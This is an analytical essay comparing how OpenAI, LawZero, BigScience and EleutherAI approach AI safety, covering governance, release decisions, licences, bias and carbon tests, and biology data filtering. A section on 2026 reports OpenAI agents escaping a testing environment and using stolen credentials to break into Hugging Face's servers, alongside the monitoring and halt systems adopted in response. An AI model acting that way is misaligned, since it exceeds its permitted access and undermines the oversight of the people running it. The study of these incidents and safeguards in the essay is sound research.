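Accounts still differ on whether safety concerns led to Altman's dismissal. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

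In late 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. It proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, arguing that the founders had chosen the nonprofit form to keep profit from driving the development of AGI. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

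The restructuring took effect in October 2025. It made the business a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to halt a release. The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it.

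These conditions matter because OpenAI's own safety policy leaves much to the chief executive. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the April 2025 version and finds that the chief executive could reject the internal safety group's recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board's safety committee only had oversight of such decisions. The paper concludes that the framework "requests" safety measures but "demands" none. That is partly true of any voluntary policy, but a committee that can stop a release is a stronger check than one that reviews decisions.

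State officials could impose these legally binding safety conditions on OpenAI, ten years after its founding, only because it had begun as a charity. Attorneys general in the United States supervise charitable assets but have no comparable say over how an ordinary technology company arranges its ownership.

The Foundation no longer builds models. Besides its oversight role, it makes grants, starting with $100 million for life sciences and curing diseases, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

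### Pauses and dismissals in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described its new monitoring tools, which are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the training run or evaluation. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman acknowledged that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

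A month later another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

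Stopping frontier training sets a company back in a close race, so these pauses are real restraint, and they came after OpenAI had lifted the cap on profits. But OpenAI paused in response to failures that had already happened, whereas it had held back GPT-2 because of harms it only expected.

On 2 October, the day after training resumed, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the company said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the breach.

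The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside OpenAI.

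The public evidence doesn't show who is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI has given its staff a reason to be guarded with outside evaluators, whose reports depend on what staff tell them. But if OpenAI is right, a nonprofit with secrets to protect might have done the same.

### What changed along with the legal form

GPT-2's nine-month release comes closest to a fair test of whether investors affected OpenAI's safety practice, because OpenAI's legal form changed during the release while the model stayed the same. OpenAI kept to its schedule after it created the for-profit company and after Microsoft invested, so investors had no visible effect on the release. But they had had little time to apply pressure, and OpenAI did not yet have a product to sell.

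OpenAI had begun to move away from openness before it had any investors. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's annual tax filings and found that the nonprofit dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities in 2018. The nonprofit kept its references to safety until the 2024 filing, when it cut them and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

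OpenAI tested more after it took investors. In 2019, a few partners studied whether GPT-2 could be used for propaganda and how easily its text fooled readers. In 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattack skills and ran a vast automated search for jailbreaks. This contradicts the prediction that a builder tests less once it gives up nonprofit control. The increase does not show that investors made OpenAI more careful, because a model that can find flaws in a browser needs far more testing than GPT-2 did. OpenAI's $130 million in donations could not have paid for either the model or the tests.

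OpenAI's promises got weaker. Altman's 2026 principles leave out the charter's commitment to stop competing and help a rival, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Investors may have wanted the old commitment gone, but competition is an equally good explanation. OpenAI had few rivals in language models in 2018 and many by 2026. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause in 2026, although the trust that controls it has a public mandate.

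The people at OpenAI also changed. All seven people who signed the original GPT-2 announcement had left by the end of 2024, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, helped found Anthropic. A change in OpenAI's caution could therefore reflect who was making the decisions rather than who owned the company. Some recent safety work also responds to new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act, neither of which existed in 2019.

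Investors' clearest effect was on who controlled OpenAI. In 2023, employees' valuable shares and Microsoft's job offers helped defeat a board that had full legal authority, and the terms of the 2024 funding pushed OpenAI to remove the cap on returns. A nonprofit with no shares to sell could not have faced either pressure in the same form. OpenAI's history is therefore better evidence that outside money weakens a nonprofit's control over a model builder than that it makes the builder test less or release models more recklessly.

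### LawZero's attempt to stay outside the race

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, advised OpenAI when it launched in 2015. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to work on safer AI away from commercial and government pressure. It started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors.

Its research follows the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and colleagues published that February. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers could use the system as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance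 of harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

The paper is a design and a research agenda. It presents no trained Scientist AI, so there is no release decision to compare with GPT-2's. It also leaves open whether a system can become very good at prediction without acquiring something like goals, and sceptics of the approach doubt that it can.

LawZero does not need to win a race to AGI to fulfil its mandate, so it lacks one of the reasons OpenAI gave for taking investors. But it may need more money later. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero plans to demonstrate its method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models.

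## BigScience and BLOOM: a research consortium on a public supercomputer

BigScience was a research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, but BigScience published the weights for anyone to download. The workshop had no investors of its own, and its members wanted to settle ethical questions before training. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), an account by some of the organisers, members called the usual approach "train first, ask questions later".

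### Who paid and who decided

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 about Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 AI chips. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the two public bodies behind the machine discussed how AI researchers could use it. They soon settled on training a very large language model. Companies were training most such models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt.

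The French state granted the computing time to train BLOOM on the Jean Zay supercomputer, which took three and a half months. A copy of BigScience's model card lists the funders as the French government, Hugging Face and the organisations that employed the contributors. Hugging Face also supplied storage and some of the computing for development and for smaller versions of BLOOM. Most participants seem to have been volunteers, judging by a closing survey that only 24 people answered.

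More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution from 365 of them. They worked in 30 groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. The groups made decisions by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. This was slow, and the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Two employees of the company Hugging Face managed the programme, and the company often assigned its own resources to finish work as deadlines approached. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

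The organisers considered setting up a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let people from industry join without a formal agreement between BigScience and their employers. It also meant BigScience could not pay contributors or buy licences for data.

### Choosing and cleaning the data

BigScience put much of its effort into the training text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.6-terabyte collection in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of it, partly at events with local groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Any three people fluent in a language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing.

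The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. BigScience needed the extra text to make full use of its computing time and wanted a model that researchers could compare with earlier ones. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicted with the project's values of consent and privacy, because it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote the pages and ask their permission.

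BigScience did ask some providers, including the newspaper Le Monde. It also held a week-long event at which legal scholars answered questions about nine jurisdictions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes a more ambitious plan by BigScience members, in which an international network of organisations would host data and sign agreements with the providers about how others could use it. BigScience did not have time to set up the network fully before training started.

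The web-page filters removed text not written by people for people, such as spam and computer-generated pages. Native speakers set the cut-offs for each language and listed words typical of pornographic spam, with instructions to keep insults and words for race or sexual orientation off the lists. In another project, a cruder block list had removed text about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience's word filter removed only about 1% of documents. None of the filters targeted dangerous knowledge, unlike Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material four years later.

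To protect privacy, BigScience searched the OSCAR pages for patterns that looked like email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers, social media handles or internet addresses, and redacted them. Pattern matching cannot recognise names. Some members had built a better tool, muliwai, which used language models to find personal details in more than 100 languages. It translated a sentence and checked whether it found the same details in the translation. BigScience did not use muliwai on ROOTS because there was too much text, nobody knew how the changes would affect training, and its supercomputer slot was approaching. Laurençon and colleagues concede that the simpler redaction was "far from exhaustive".

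BigScience had no competitor to beat, but the timetable of a public grant still cut its privacy work short.

### The charter and the model card

BigScience's ethical charter commits members to inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility, which includes responsibility for the environment. Members drafted it together and adopted the final version through a questionnaire, so that people without time for the discussions could take part. Anyone who disagreed with one of the values had a right to object.

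The charter says that the model will be released openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". It does not specify which risks would be serious enough to delay or stop publication, or who would decide. Companies began publishing such thresholds only in 2023, so BigScience was not behind the practice of its time.

The charter was the closest thing BigScience had to a mandate, and the project's safeguards largely match it. Members worked on consent, privacy, bias and energy use, which matter to the people who supply the data or are affected by the model's mistakes. The charter does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, and BigScience did no work on them. This fits the earlier point that an organization's noncommercial form protects safety testing only if its mandate includes that testing.

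BigScience members wrote BLOOM's model card together in live sessions. It covers intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and known limitations. The card became one of the sources for the restrictions in BLOOM's licence.

### Bias, toxicity and carbon

BigScience published its test results in November 2022, four months after it released the model. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports a bias test using pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The prompts asked the model which sentence was more likely or realistic. A model with no preference should score 50%. BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French. Its highest scores were on religion, at 53.8% and 53.0%.

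This is only weak evidence that BLOOM was unbiased. A model that did not understand the prompts and answered at random would also score about 50%, and BLOOM's average results on several English comprehension tasks were close to chance. The test also covered two of BLOOM's 46 natural languages. Le Scao and colleagues call the study preliminary and note that researchers had few materials for measuring bias in other languages.

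The BLOOM paper reproduces results from HELM, a benchmark that another research group ran on many language models. BLOOM was slightly more toxic than average in English, about average for bias, and among the best models for fairness. BigScience could have left out the toxicity result, so including it gives some support to the prediction that noncommercial builders disclose unflattering findings.

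The carbon accounting was more thorough. BigScience estimated that training BLOOM caused 81 tonnes of emissions.

| Source of emissions | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing the equipment | 11 |
| Electricity used in training | 25 |
| Idle equipment and the rest of the computing cluster | 45 |

Estimates for other models usually cover only emissions from electricity. By that narrower measure, BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes, compared with about 70 for OPT-175B, a Meta model of nearly the same size, and about 500 for GPT-3. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT-175B but emitted less because its computer was in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. BigScience also disclosed that the final training run accounted for only 37% of the workshop's computing emissions, with test runs and evaluation making up the rest.

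### What BigScience left out

After the main training, BigScience trained BLOOM further on 83 datasets covering 16 kinds of task, such as translation and summarising. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, was much better at following instructions. But BigScience did not train either model to refuse harmful requests, and it did not test whether they could help someone make a weapon, write malware or produce propaganda.

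Some companies were already training models to avoid harmful answers. In April 2022, Anthropic described how it had used human feedback to make an assistant helpful and harmless. Such training would have protected BLOOM's users from accidental harm, but as with any open-weight model, it would have done little against deliberate misuse.

Dangerous-capability evaluation was rarer. OpenAI published its report on such tests of GPT-4 eight months after BLOOM's release. Such tests would probably have found little to worry about in BLOOM, which solved only 15.5% of a set of short programming problems on its first attempt, roughly half the rate of OpenAI's specialised Codex model. It was therefore unlikely to be much use to a hacker.

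A model does not need to program well to write propaganda. BLOOM was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and BigScience could have repeated the Middlebury Institute's 2019 study of extremist text with one of its smaller models. Its failure to do so is harder to excuse than its lack of weapons tests, because the method was public and OpenAI had itself been a nonprofit when it began working on GPT-2's misuse.

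### Meta's gate and BigScience's licence

In May 2022, two months before BLOOM came out, Meta announced OPT-175B. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters but gave out the largest only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Zhang and colleagues argued that the whole research community should help define risk and harm, which it could do only if it had models to study.

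The two releases make a good comparison because the models were so similar in size and both developers gave out weights.

| | BLOOM | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Volunteers and Hugging Face, on a public computer | Meta |
| Access to the largest model | Anyone who accepts the licence | Approved researchers |
| Training data | New corpus, documented source by source | Mostly existing public datasets |
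| Bias tests | English and French | English |
| Record of training problems | Published | Published |

Meta, a company, was more cautious than BigScience about releasing its model's weights and just as open about its model's faults. It reported that OPT-175B scored 69.5 on an English version of the sentence-pair test, where higher scores mean more bias, while GPT-3, a competitor's model, scored 67.2. These scores are not comparable with BLOOM's, because BigScience changed both the sentences and the scoring.

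Making people apply for access would have conflicted with BigScience's aim of opening large models to those whom companies had shut out, and somebody would have had to judge the applications. Meta also had a famous name to protect, while few people would have blamed a loose group of volunteers for a scandal. Either explanation could account for why Meta restricted access and BigScience did not, even if Meta's staff cared no more about safety.

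BigScience did restrict access to its data, directly distributing only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS after considering licences, privacy risks and its agreements with the providers. Users first had to commit to the ethical charter, and researchers who needed the full corpus could apply to join projects that were analysing it. These restrictions protected the people who appeared in the training text, whereas Meta's also limited who could misuse the model.

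BigScience released BLOOM's weights under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a type of behavioural-use licence that lets anyone use a model but forbids certain uses. BigScience (2022) lists 13 forbidden uses of BLOOM. Several concern deception and abuse, such as impersonating people, harassing them, or spreading false information to harm them. Others are aimed at institutions and forbid using BLOOM to interpret medical results, predict whether someone will commit a crime, or make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights.

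The list does not mention weapons or malware, so only the general ban on breaking the law would cover them. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a model derived from it, including a new model trained to imitate BLOOM's answers, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. BigScience released its source code separately under an ordinary open-source licence.

### Do behavioural-use licences work?

A licence of this kind can influence people who intend to obey it. A hospital's lawyers would probably stop staff from using BLOOM to interpret test results, and a software company would hesitate to sell it to the police. The restrictions also apply to every lawful copy of the model, unlike a developer's usage policy for its own website. They cost almost nothing, which matters to a project without a budget for monitoring. If BigScience discovered a serious abuse, the licence would give it grounds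 to object even if no law forbade the conduct.

The licence would be hard to enforce. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no connection to a copy running on someone else's computer. It could learn of a breach only if the user disclosed it or somebody complained. The licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", a group that never formed a legal entity, so it is unclear who would take legal action. The copyright permission is also described as irrevocable, and the only clause that ends any permission deals with patent lawsuits.

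The restrictions can also be too broad for honest users. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments, one user raised "a serious concern" about the rule that people must label machine-generated text in any context. Read literally, this would apply to a single machine-translated sentence in a private email. The ban on medical advice also covers harmless questions about a cold. The effect resembles over-refusal, except that the rules restrict only people who read and follow the licence, since a spammer would ignore them.

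Many programmers object on principle to the use restrictions in BLOOM's licence. The standard definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on fields of use, so the licence does not qualify as open source. Supporters see the restrictions as the licence's main purpose. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, an explanation from the group that helped to write the licence, presents them as a meaningful departure from ordinary software licensing.

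Evidence that RAIL licences changed what people did with models is hard to find. The licence did spread, and *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes a version with almost the same terms that other developers can apply to their own language models or to models that generate other kinds of content. Adoption shows that developers like the licence, but it doesn't show whether users obey it. Compliance is hard to measure once people have downloaded a model.

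A licence is therefore a much weaker safeguard against a determined abuser than Meta's access restrictions, though a restricted model can still leak. The licence probably discourages careless use by organisations that have something to lose.

### What StarCoder kept and improved

BigScience's organisers later started BigCode, which applied the same open approach to models that write code. Hugging Face led it with the software company ServiceNow, and they released the StarCoder model in 2023. Like BigScience, BigCode published its model weights, documented its training data and used a RAIL licence. It also dealt with several problems that BigScience had left unsolved.

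Programmers could opt out by asking BigCode to remove their code from the training data. BigScience could not realistically offer this to the people who wrote millions of web pages, but public code is usually in a known user's account. An opt-out is still weaker than consent, because programmers have to hear about the dataset first, and a request made after training does not change the weights that people have already downloaded.

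BigCode was also more careful about copyright. A bug had limited most of BigScience's code to programs under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms. BigCode selected code under permissive licences, which set few conditions on reuse.

To remove personal data, BigCode trained a detector for details such as names, email addresses and passwords. BigScience members had built muliwai for a similar purpose. The problem is more pressing in code because programmers sometimes leave working passwords in their files by mistake, and a model that memorised one could reveal it to a stranger.

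The licence also became firmer. Under BigCode's terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, permission to use the model depends on obeying the restrictions. A user who breaks them may therefore lose that permission and infringe copyright. This would give the developer a stronger case in court than a broken promise would, but the developer would still have to find out about the breach.

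## EleutherAI: from open replication to models built for safety research

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. Five years later, it was training models to find out whether a safety measure would still work after open release. In between, it argued explicitly for publishing model weights, and enough has happened since to test that argument.

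### From a chat server to an institute

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI on Discord, a chat platform. The year before, Leahy had dropped a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own, which they called the Pile. It contains 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, code and film subtitles. According to EleutherAI's *Year One*, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, announced its support the day after the paper on the Pile appeared.

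The group released GPT-J, with six billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Each was the largest publicly downloadable model of its kind at the time. Some members also contributed to BLOOM.

By then the volunteers' full-time jobs had become the group's main obstacle, and in early 2023 it incorporated as a nonprofit research institute. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists its funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the chip-rental company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. The NonProfit Times reported that the new legal form let it accept money from companies such as Hugging Face. Most of these funders are businesses, and several gain when more people use open models. None can take a profit from EleutherAI, but their funding would probably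 make it awkward for the institute to conclude that open release is a mistake.

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff. Its stated mission includes research on the interpretability of open models (how they work internally) and their alignment (making them behave as intended). BigScience's charter had no goal this specific. If a noncommercial builder's safety work depends on its mandate, EleutherAI should do more safety work than BigScience did.

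### Leahy's case for release

In 2021 Leahy explained the group's reasoning in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The essay starts from the needs of safety researchers, who must have a model's weights to trace how it arrives at an answer, and must have large models to study abilities that appear only at that size, such as learning a task from a few examples. Leahy thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might simply be a much larger GPT-3. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so researchers had a chance to study such models while they were still fairly safe.

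This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but not for giving it to everyone. Meta's restricted release of OPT-175B later met much of the same need. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, object that keeping weights private mainly shuts out people outside the few organisations with large models.

Leahy also argued that secrecy came too late, because more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published its paper. In Leahy's view, the paper showed that anyone with enough money could get similar results by enlarging a known design. Companies in the United States, China and South Korea were already doing so. Leahy expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought they could afford their own models anyway.

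These percentages are guesses. The reasoning also covers only well-funded actors, while open release mostly helps people who could never have trained a model themselves. Leahy also overestimated how easy replication would be. He wrote that if volunteers with donated computing can build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone can, but EleutherAI never built one that size. GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out 20 months after GPT-3, has about a ninth as many parameters, and the groups that matched GPT-3 in 2022 used Meta's money or a French state supercomputer.

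The last part of the essay concerns propaganda and spam. Leahy called language models a "Photoshop for text", as Hugh Zhang had when arguing for the release of GPT-2, and thought society needed to study these attacks and build defences. Leahy also thought restricting a model to an API was security theatre that cost companies almost nothing. But one person with a language model can produce thousands of messages, whereas someone has to make each Photoshop picture by hand, and a company that restricts its model to an API can cut off a spammer.

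Leahy said EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. In practice, this meant staying behind the commercial labs and relying on them to discover the dangers first. The rule is sensible for a small group, but it ignores the difference between a model that a few companies have and one that anybody can download.

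Leahy later left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not publish its models by default. Some critics called this a reversal. Leahy denied it, saying that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything.

### What people did with the models

The promised research followed, and Black and colleagues could already list several studies that earlier public releases had made possible. In one, Carlini and colleagues measured how much of the Pile EleutherAI's models could repeat word for word, and found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of it. Such memorisation is a privacy risk, and they could measure it properly only because they had both the weights and the training text. In another, Meng and colleagues found where GPT-J stored particular facts and changed those facts.

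EleutherAI designed its next models, the Pythia suite of 2023, for this kind of work. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order and published 154 snapshots of each from different points in training, so researchers can study when a model learned something and whether larger models learn it sooner. Companies rarely publish the material needed for this, which suggests Leahy was right about the research.

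In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, trained GPT-J further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism and antisemitism. He let the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post thousands of messages on the board without telling the people there, and offered the model for download. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, soon blocked access.

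The direct harm was probably small because the board was already full of such messages, but the episode counts against Leahy's claim about which actors matter. Kilcher was an individual, not a government or a troll farm, and could hardly have made GPT-4chan without a free model to start from. EleutherAI had published GPT-J under a licence without use restrictions, so it lacked even the weak legal grounds for objecting that BigScience had. The only effective response came from the company that hosted the file.

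### Books3 and the Common Pile

Books3, one part of the Pile, held the text of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Meta and other companies used Books3 to train models, and authors sued several of these companies. In 2023 the main host took the collection down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. A US judge ruled in 2025 that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but said that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales might win.

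EleutherAI named its sources, which made Books3 easy for authors to find. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on collections of books, but described them too vaguely for outsiders to check for particular titles. A builder that discloses its data therefore takes on a legal risk that a secretive one avoids, and EleutherAI has no commercial revenue to pay for lawyers.

In June 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. To show that such data was good enough, EleutherAI and its partners trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. The Common Pile deals with the copyright problem, but openly licensed text can still contain dangerous information, for example in virology papers.

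### Filtering biology out of the training data

Two months later, EleutherAI and collaborators at the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford published a study of that second problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) examines whether a developer could keep a model from learning dangerous biology at all.

They used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for the dangerous material. It is a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Its questions cover background knowledge that experts consider related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which they used as examples of what to remove.

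The filter had two stages. The first used a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text, which Meta's language model Llama 3.3 had extracted from the example papers. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. About nine in ten documents passed without being flagged. In the second stage, a small AI classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless, such as general biology.

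O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of the Pythia models. They trained each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mix with more specialised text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the final mix. The "weak filter" model was the same, except that flagged documents stayed in the final mix if the classifier cleared them. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in their knowledge came from the filtering.

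Building the classifier and running even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, so a builder with the resources to train a model can also use the filter.

Guessing would score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and cannot compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on that version too.

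| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 43% | 34% | 35% |
| Dual-use biology, answers rated separately | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test of 57 subjects) | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 58% | 56% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing, and filtering barely reduced their general ability. They still beat guessing by about ten points on the multiple-choice version, so some knowledge or test-taking skill remained. The unfiltered model was not very good at the subject either. The researchers had stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard test, and they say their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. The result shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a weak model, which may be easier than keeping it out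 of a strong one.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with the weights can try to teach a filtered model what was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers the filter was meant to catch. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

They compared this with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking failed more than ten times sooner than filtering. It also failed after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training did not give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge. A user who adapts a filtered model to other documents is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

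The researchers concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of actually dangerous text would be harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore stop amateurs more reliably than a well-funded group with its own experts, which would also need the model less.

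A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them, because they could still read and reason about biology. A model that can search the web could find such text on its own. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped here, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

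Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In other studies, models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere, whereas precise technical facts come from a small number of documents. They also reported that teaching models false biology gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazard test.

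### Support, challenges and adoption since 2025

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering still works as models get larger. They filtered medical content out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective with size. An unfiltered model could match the medical knowledge of their largest filtered model with about one thirtieth of the computing if the filter removed whole documents, and about one seven-thousandth if it removed individual words. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. These results support O'Brien and colleagues' main finding, but on a different subject and in models far smaller than those now in use.

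Later studies built on the method. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software tool that can trace what a model knows to particular words in its training text, and demonstrates it on one of the filtered EleutherAI models. Such tracing could lead to filters that keep more of the harmless text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

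The most direct challenge came in October, from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it, because the speed of relearning also depends on how the weights encode what the model already knows. The researchers then tested EleutherAI's models and found that changes to the weights could eliminate or even reverse the filtered model's advantage while leaving the models' answers the same. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

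They ran each experiment only three times, for a few hundred training updates, while O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps. A longer trial might restore part of the gap. But a safeguard for open weights has to work against people who choose their own methods, so the burden of proof is on those who rely on filtering. The challengers do not dispute that the filtered models had less of the targeted knowledge when EleutherAI released them.

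O'Brien, the lead researcher, has also become more pessimistic, and worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* in autumn 2026 that the study had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". The paper had played down the danger of supplying text in the prompt, on the grounds that anyone who could find the text could also read it. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake, because AI agents do so much of the work that even an expert benefits greatly from them.

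Developers of biology models that process genes or proteins instead of text have also relied on filtering. The Arc Institute, a Californian nonprofit, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for its open model Evo 2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2's internal workings still held information about how viruses behave, comparable to that in an unfiltered model.

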